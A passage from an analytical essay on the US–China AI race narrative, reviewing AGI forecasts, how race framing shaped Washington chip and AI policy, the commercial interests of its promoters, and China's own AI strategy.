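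The scorecard on Aschenbrenner also lists a February 2026 forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 25 percent by 2029 and 50 percent by 2033. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those odds may now be too cautious. But on those figures, there was an even chance that ordinary AI would have at least seven more years to spread. Diffusion would matter during that time even if those who see the race as a sprint to AGI were eventually proved right.

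### How the race story took hold in Washington

According to Transformer, American talk of an AI race with China began in 2017, when China's State Council set a goal for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Companies soon began using the idea to their advantage. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting uses such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

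At first the race had no particular finish line. Under Biden, especially after ChatGPT's release, some officials came to share the sprinters' view of AGI as the finish line, which gave them a strong reason to slow China down by restricting its access to chips.

The Trump administration was divided about what winning the AI race meant. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". That was premature, since neither Aschenbrenner nor *AI 2027* had predicted AGI before 2027. David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, defined winning as having the world run on American technology. Officials therefore kept calling it a race but changed the goal from AGI to market share abroad, neither of which is Ding's measure.

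Critics point out that people who promote the idea of a US–China AI race have profited from it. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the AI Action Plan, in support of requests that included looser copyright rules. Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that has managed over $1.5 billion.

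These interests are a good reason to check the claims, but they don't make the claims false. Transformer's evidence about China is more useful. AI Plus doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and China's economic planners have compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, as Ding does. Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI is, and several argue that it needs a body. This makes a state-run race to AGI unlikely for now. But China funds frontier research, and several of its companies say they are pursuing AGI.

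Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded some of the research groups that Transformer says shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses this and criticizes those groups, so bias in their favor is unlikely.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race to a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. A Chinese official who reads that America is racing for dominance has a reason to race too. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI plan had made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

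This possibility also makes the forecasts harder to score. If Beijing merged its labs in 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues would look right, but American warnings and chip controls might have helped cause the merger. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. If Aschenbrenner's warning led American labs to improve their security, and China then failed to steal their methods, his prediction of theft would look wrong partly because the labs had acted on it.
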